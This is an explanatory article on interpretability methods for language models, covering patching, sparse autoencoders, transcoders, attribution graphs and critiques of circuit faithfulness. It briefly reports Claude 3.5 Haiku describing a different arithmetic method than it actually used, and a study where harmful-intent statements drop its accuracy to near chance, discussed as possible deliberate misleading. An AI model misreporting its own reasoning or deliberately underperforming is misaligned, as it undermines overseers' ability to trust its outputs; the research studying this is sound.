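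*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the output by a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", partly because this measure can also detect components that make the right answer less likely. Suppose the difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt, and patching one MLP block lowers it from 4 to 1. The patch produces 3 of the 8 units of difference between the prompts, or about 38%.

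The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that keep track of the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common, because it is the same in both runs. In the Louvre experiment, that includes whatever makes the model answer with a city at all.

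The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a prompt of random words is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already incorporates the head's output, so a researcher who ran only this test would miss the head. Replacing one part at a time in the "Nobel Peace" prompt with its counterpart from the random prompt reveals the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, because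 the behaviour fails when any one of them is replaced.

### Estimating every patch at once

Each patch requires another run of the model. GPT-2 XL (2019) has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. *AtP* (2024) notes that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of places to patch.

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. The software that trains neural networks can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation. If a is the activation in the run that the researcher wants to patch, a′ is the activation from the other run, and M is the logit difference, then

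effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

A researcher can therefore estimate all the patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Nanda calculated in *Attribution Patching* that this is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL case. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the same formula to the connections between components.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. If M were a² and the patch raised a from 1 to 3, M would rise by 8, from 1 to 9. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the formula predicts a rise of only 2 × 2 = 4. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

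Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections had looked at the curvature of the patched component itself, which had almost no correlation with the curvature that matters. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the approximation:

correction = ½ (a′ − a)² × (second derivative of M)

In the example, the correction is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, exactly the missing amount. It is less exact in real models, but splitting each patch into five smaller steps and correcting every step reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. If the correction is about as large as the original estimate, as it is here, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

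*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 caused 80% of the error, and that a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well. A few exact patches could therefore repair many estimates. Nanda had always recommended using attribution patching to make a shortlist, which researchers then check with real patches. Those checks miss any important component that the estimate leaves off the list.

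### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known early circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

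Wang and colleagues worked backwards, looking for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those heads. They introduced path patching for this purpose. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives, whereas path patching changes only what a chosen component receives. The circuit they found has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
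2. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S is for subject) pick up this signal and write it to the residual stream, where it changes the queries of a third group of heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. This third group, the "name mover heads", attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

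Surprisingly, two heads reliably lowered the logit of the right name, perhaps because this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. More troublingly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

With everything outside the circuit set to average values, the logit difference was still 87% of the original. But a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit, came even closer to the full model's score, so a close match doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore used a harder test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with the same logit difference. This was roughly true for random sets of heads. But when they searched for sets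 that would break the match, they found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle ("Mary had a good day"), and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

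### Training a network to find features

An attention head is a large component that may do many unrelated things in other contexts. To trace circuits in finer detail, researchers often use features from a sparse autoencoder. They run the language model on a large amount of text, with its weights fixed, and record the activation x at one place. The autoencoder then computes

c = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

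x̂ = W_dec c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c gives the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up feature directions. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce a loss, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives as

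loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the feature strengths in c)

The left-hand term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The other term penalises feature use, which pushes most feature strengths to zero.

Suppose the autoencoder can describe an activation with two features of total strength 5, leaving a squared error of 0.5, or with six features of total strength 8, leaving an error of 0.1. If α is 0.1, the losses are 1.0 and 0.9, so training favours the six features. If α is 0.2, the losses are 1.5 and 1.7, so it favours the two. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, a high α loses information, while a low α tends to give features that are harder to interpret. The features therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of α. The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers had to look at the features to discover that many make sense to people.

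A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but it doesn't show how the model gets from there to the next point. Transcoders, which have the same design but learn to turn an MLP block's input into its output, cover that step. The loss in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Each feature has one vector that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it, much like a neuron. There are many more of them, however. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features in every layer of the Qwen3 models, and says that training a transcoder can take billions of tokens.

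### From transcoders to an attribution graph

If researchers replace every MLP block with a transcoder, they get a replacement model whose computation runs through features that they can try to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes circuits shorter, because one feature can do what would otherwise take a chain of similar features in successive layers. (It can also misrepresent the model. In a toy model with a known circuit, *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* showed that these transcoders can rewrite several steps as one.)

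The replacement only roughly copies the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text.

To study one prompt, they correct the copy's errors on that prompt. They run the original model on it, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* notes that the resulting "local replacement model" "preserves the original MLP outputs". It matches the original exactly on that prompt only because the researchers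 have added whatever was missing, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple multiplication:

edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how well the vector that s writes matches the vector that t reads, after any transfer between positions by the fixed attention weights. If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges into it. An attribution graph consists of these edges, with the prompt's tokens at one end, the output logits at the other, and features and error nodes between them.

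Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

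*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have learned from similar sentences that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

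In the graph, a group of "Dallas" features activates a group of "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". So the intermediate step appears in the graph, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

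Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any results, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals.

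For the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues first traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. When they then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have responded like this. The later part of the computation evidently takes a state and outputs its capital. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to make stronger changes when they inserted features for places that are not US states, which suggests that those features fit the circuit less well.

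The swap doesn't measure how much "Texas" and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer. Setting features to negative values goes further than switching them off, and activating "California" puts the model in a state that the Dallas prompt would never produce. The experiments therefore show that the two-step route exists and can determine the answer, but not that it normally contributes more than the shortcut.

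Lindsey and colleagues found other intermediate steps in the same way. For a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. On addition problems, separate circuits handle the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, but the model describes a different method when asked how it got the answer.

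### What the graphs leave out

If an MLP block adds 5 to a feature's input and the transcoder's reconstruction accounts for 4, an error node supplies the remaining 1. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show which words in the prompt produced that contribution or how it would change if the words changed. In the Dallas example, the researchers could still follow the main steps. In another case, the model refused a scrambled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

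Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attends to particular earlier words. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already worked out this step in much smaller models. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise showed the model copying the letter B from beside "1945", but not how it had picked that option.

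Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was off, but would have to pick that feature out from tens of millions of inactive ones.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper come from that quarter, so readers shouldn't take the Dallas graph as typical. The researchers add that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure of a quarter is their informal judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so the rate for randomly chosen prompts could well be different.

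### Tracing circuits through neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and introduce the error nodes, so it would be convenient to do without them. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with neurons and found neurons much worse. But Arora and colleagues pointed out that the comparison only involved discarding neurons with weak activations, not running the tracing method on the neurons themselves.

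Arora and colleagues traced circuits made of MLP neurons in January 2026. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by estimated effect, then tested the top ones on 40 other pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With a circuit of about 200, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when all the other MLP neurons were set to their average values. It lost nearly all of that preference when only the circuit's neurons were set to their averages.

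Earlier studies had reported that circuits made of neurons needed to be far larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why their neuron circuits were smaller. First, the earlier studies had measured the output that an MLP block writes to the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, a method called RelP gave a better estimate of each neuron's effect by treating the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while computing the gradient. RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and it needs one backward pass where the previous method, integrated gradients, used ten.

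They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Tracing produced 257 neurons with large effects, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they chose the 23, so this is not an independent rediscovery in a different model. The steering results are better evidence. Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable number changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for instance, produced the capitals of other states.

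Across 50 questions of this type, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit are harder to explain, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why a threat changes the answer

Arora and colleagues' method also holds attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from November 2025 examined a case where that was the main question. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but only 62 (48.1%) when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

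They considered three explanations. The first was that the statement changed which answer the model represented as correct, but a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The second was that the model selected the right answer and reversed it in a later layer, but the heads that normally select the answer were often attending to the wrong one.

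The remaining explanation was interference with those heads. The researchers measured which features raised or lowered the match between the heads' queries and keys. They found a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. When the query contained this feature and the key contained a "harm detection" feature, attention fell sharply. The refuse-and-redirect feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature. The heads seem to attend less to the correct answer mostly because it looks harmful, rather than because it is correct.

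Steering against the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Applying this steering only to the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which ties the result much more closely to the proposed mechanism than steering the whole model would. Weakening the "harm detection" feature on the right answer didn't reliably help, but strengthening it on the wrong answer brought accuracy back to 81%. The researchers suggest that the assessment of harm may be spread over several features and layers.

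An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance. A model that deliberately misled dangerous people would be wrong nearly every time, so this result looks more like a disrupted selection process than a plan to mislead. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, still scored 100% when given the harmful statements, but the researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or only extended it to these questions. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

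### One token at a time

In all of these studies, the output is a single token or a choice between two: Mary or John, Austin or Sacramento, "is" or "are", A or B. This makes the effect of an intervention easy to measure. Most current uses of language models require hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token would have its own attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours. At one hour each, a 500-token answer would take 500 hours, even if every graph were successful. Arora and colleagues have since automated much of this work, but someone would still have to combine the results into an explanation of the whole answer.

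The prompts are also short, and the researchers chose tasks on which they expected to find something. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because a simple procedure solves it, and they generated their sentences from 15 templates. Arora and colleagues came closer to ordinary text by tracing circuits without matched pairs of sentences. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits, but the task was still subject-verb agreement. A circuit found under these conditions may not carry over even to a closely related model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small number of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

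## How can a circuit or feature explanation be wrong?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference when they set the other heads to average values. Researchers often cite such scores as evidence that a circuit is right. A high score shows that the circuit's output resembles the model's, but not that the model produces its output the same way. Since 2024, several studies have found circuits and features that score well but are still poor explanations.

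Four terms recur in these studies. A circuit is faithful if it matches the computation the model performs, although researchers usually measure only whether it gives the same output. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it includes nothing else. It is specific if it matters more for this behaviour than for others. Faithfulness and completeness are not enough on their own, since the whole model has both but explains nothing.

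### Scoring a circuit

A common formula for faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also use, compares three runs of the model:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each quantity is a logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose it is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.5 with only the circuit left working. Then

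faithfulness = (2.5 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.3 / 2.8 = 0.82

The circuit recovers 82% of the difference that the ablation removed. If a milder ablation left a difference of 2.0 with everything ablated, a circuit that reached 2.5 would score only (2.5 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.5. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it does worse than the fully ablated model.

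A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same methods. They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit in several reasonable ways.

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, but their circuit also specifies which head passes information to which. Ablating individual connections at the token positions they named therefore tests the circuit more closely. In this test the median score was well over 100%, which suggests that the parts outside the circuit normally reduce its performance. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of an average also gave lower scores, although for individual connections this difference was not statistically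 significant.

The circuit's score also depended on the choice of prompts. It was higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", though "Mary" is the right answer in both. The score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average values.

The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent because the full model's logit difference between the names was close to zero. The circuit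 matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a single score can hide large errors that cancel out.

Which connections belong in a circuit can depend on the ablation method, even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs. One of these transformers reports the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. Its attention head uses one connection only to learn the position of each token. Setting that connection to zero removes the position information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so by this test the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had appeared to fail on these transformers, but they recovered the circuit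 perfectly once the reference circuit assumed the same kind of ablation as the search.

Both answers are right in this case, because zeroing tests for everything the model needs to produce its output, while swapping tests only for what distinguishes one prompt from another. Readers therefore need to know the ablation method to interpret a faithfulness score.

### Two circuits for one task

A high score would still be persuasive if only one circuit could achieve it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a second circuit for the same name-choosing task in GPT-2. Their search gives every connection a number and adjusts these numbers through training, favoring circuits that can do the task alone, use few connections, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its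 connections.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for all the other tasks they tried, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%. When they ran the search 20 times on the name task, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, yet only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

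Part of the explanation is that the test is lenient. A circuit counts as accurate on a prompt if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, however small the lead. Many sets of connections can add up to roughly the same output, and small differences don't change the answer if the right name is far enough ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist under certain assumptions, including that the model behaves linearly for small changes.

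Fewer alternative circuits pass a stricter test. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4% when the circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. This suggests that much of the variety comes from weak tests, though an overlap of 34% is still low.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at the same time, but their own table makes this hard to accept as it stands. If A and B were independent mechanisms, B should still work after A is removed, yet removing A reduced accuracy to roughly the level of a coin toss. Perhaps the 96 shared connections matter far more than their number suggests, or setting so many connections to zero disrupts the rest of the model. A circuit that performs the task with the rest of the model disabled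 shows what its connections can do, but the full model may use them differently.

The smallest circuit they found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. Alone, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Since nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, its attention can't depend on the words in the sentence, and it presumably attends to all of them equally. It could still succeed if it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, because the wrong name occurs twice and its logit would fall further. That would be a much cruder method than the one Wang and colleagues described.

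The full model doesn't depend on this chain, since it stayed at least 99.8% accurate when Chen and colleagues cut any one of the three connections. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, which is hard to explain if the connections matter only as a chain. Chen and colleagues also found good circuits without any of the three connections when they treated the two word orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", as separate tasks. When they searched for one circuit to handle both orders without these connections, the result never reached 80%. So whether a part counts as indispensable can depend on how the researcher defines the task.

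### Why the same evidence fits several mechanisms

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine its value. A mechanism is identifiable in this sense if only one explanation passes the tests. If two explanations make the same predictions about all data of a given kind, collecting more of that data won't help distinguish them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1:

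A = X, B = X, output = A or B

A researcher keeps part A and sets part B to zero, and the output still equals X. The output is also X when the researcher keeps B and sets A to zero, or keeps both. All three candidate circuits are therefore perfectly faithful. The usual preference for small circuits makes the problem worse, because it rejects the circuit with both parts, which is the correct description, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

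A different intervention narrows the choice because the candidate explanations predict different results for it. The researcher sets X to 0 but forces A to 1, the value it would have if X were 1. The real system outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. This procedure is called an interchange intervention because it gives one part the value it would have on another input.

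Explanations of real networks are harder to test because nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. For example, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how bad the problem can get in a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several procedures give this result. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second.

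A search of every possible circuit found 85 that computed the function perfectly. On average, there were 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse procedure, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 such fits in total. So interchange interventions can separate some candidates, such as A and B in the earlier example, but not all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that methods with too much freedom in matching an algorithm to a network can find a match even in random networks.

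The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 for the smallest networks to 910,000 for the largest. It fell as a network learned more tasks at once, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so the experiment doesn't predict how many explanations a language model would allow, but Chen and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the problem disappears in GPT-2.

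When many descriptions fit, the remedy depends on why. If the researcher allowed very flexible descriptions, restricting them helps. For example, a probe that can only draw a straight boundary can fit fewer accidental patterns than one that can draw any curve. But a restriction is an assumption, and it can exclude the correct description, as the preference for small circuits did above. If the network has several routes to the same output, as with A and B, the researcher needs more varied interventions.

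A researcher may also decide that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same observations. That comparison is reassuring only when the competing explanations predict the same results for everything the researcher wants to do. Rival circuits usually predict different results, because each implies that damaging a different set of parts will stop the behaviour.

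### Circuits that vary with the prompt or serve every task

The circuits discussed so far describe a task as a whole. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a model uses the same parts across prompts, and whether those parts are specific to the task.

They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They estimated effects in two ways, with EAP-IG and with RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to trace neurons.

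To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a task's circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell on 200 other prompts. They then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they removed the other five tasks' circuits instead.

| Parts and method | Typical share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
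| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing the circuit for science questions damages addition almost as much as removing the circuit for addition does. Many of these circuits would still pass a test of necessity, since removing them usually did more harm than removing the same number and type of parts at random. They are necessary because they contain parts the model needs for everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

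Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. They usually belong to their task, but the circuit for any one prompt has little in common with the circuit for the task, so a list of the task's neurons may be a poor account of what happened on a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about 100 neurons, which is consistent with this finding because they ranked neurons by their average effect over many sentences. A neuron can have a large average effect without being among the top 10% for most prompts. In preliminary tests on one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

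However, removing the neuron circuit for the name-choosing task didn't lower accuracy on that task, and circuits for the logic task were consistent but not very important to it.

The circuits found for a task depended heavily on the estimation method. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a higher average overlap of 0.56. Similarities and differences between circuits could therefore reflect the method more than the task.

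### One circuit for several mechanisms

A circuit's parts may vary from prompt to prompt because the model has more than one way of doing the task. Most search methods can't reveal this, because they average each connection's estimated effect over all the prompts and return a single circuit. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompts certainly need different mechanisms.

They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and "entity binding" prompts, which ask, for example, which object is in box D after listing the contents of several boxes. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits that contain 5% of the model's connections:

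| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The search on the mixture put two circuits together. Rai and colleagues found that 28% of the resulting circuit's connections appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness score alone does not distinguish this combination from a single mechanism for both tasks, because the combined circuit scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit.

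A single task may include cases that a model handles with different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did this, and in 7 pairs neither did.

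A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object. Tests on first objects alone would not have revealed this drop.

The seven failures in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. For instance, a circuit for adding three numbers might also add two, while a circuit for adding two would lack a step needed to add three.

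Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They recorded which connections had large estimated effects for each prompt, then used a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar patterns. This completely separated the two tasks in every mixture they tried and largely separated the variants in the seven hardest cases. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method also relies on the same estimated effects as the circuits do, so an error in those estimates could produce both a false grouping and a matching false circuit.

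### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar test. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network that has learned nothing, the same result in a trained network is weak evidence of learning.

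In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the real and the random models. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a text.

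In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

The high scores for random networks can reflect accurate descriptions. A random network still gives the word "bank" a consistent vector wherever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "bank". The description "the word bank" is then accurate, but it describes the text and not anything the network learned to do. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ in how many different tokens a feature responds to. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while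 those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few.

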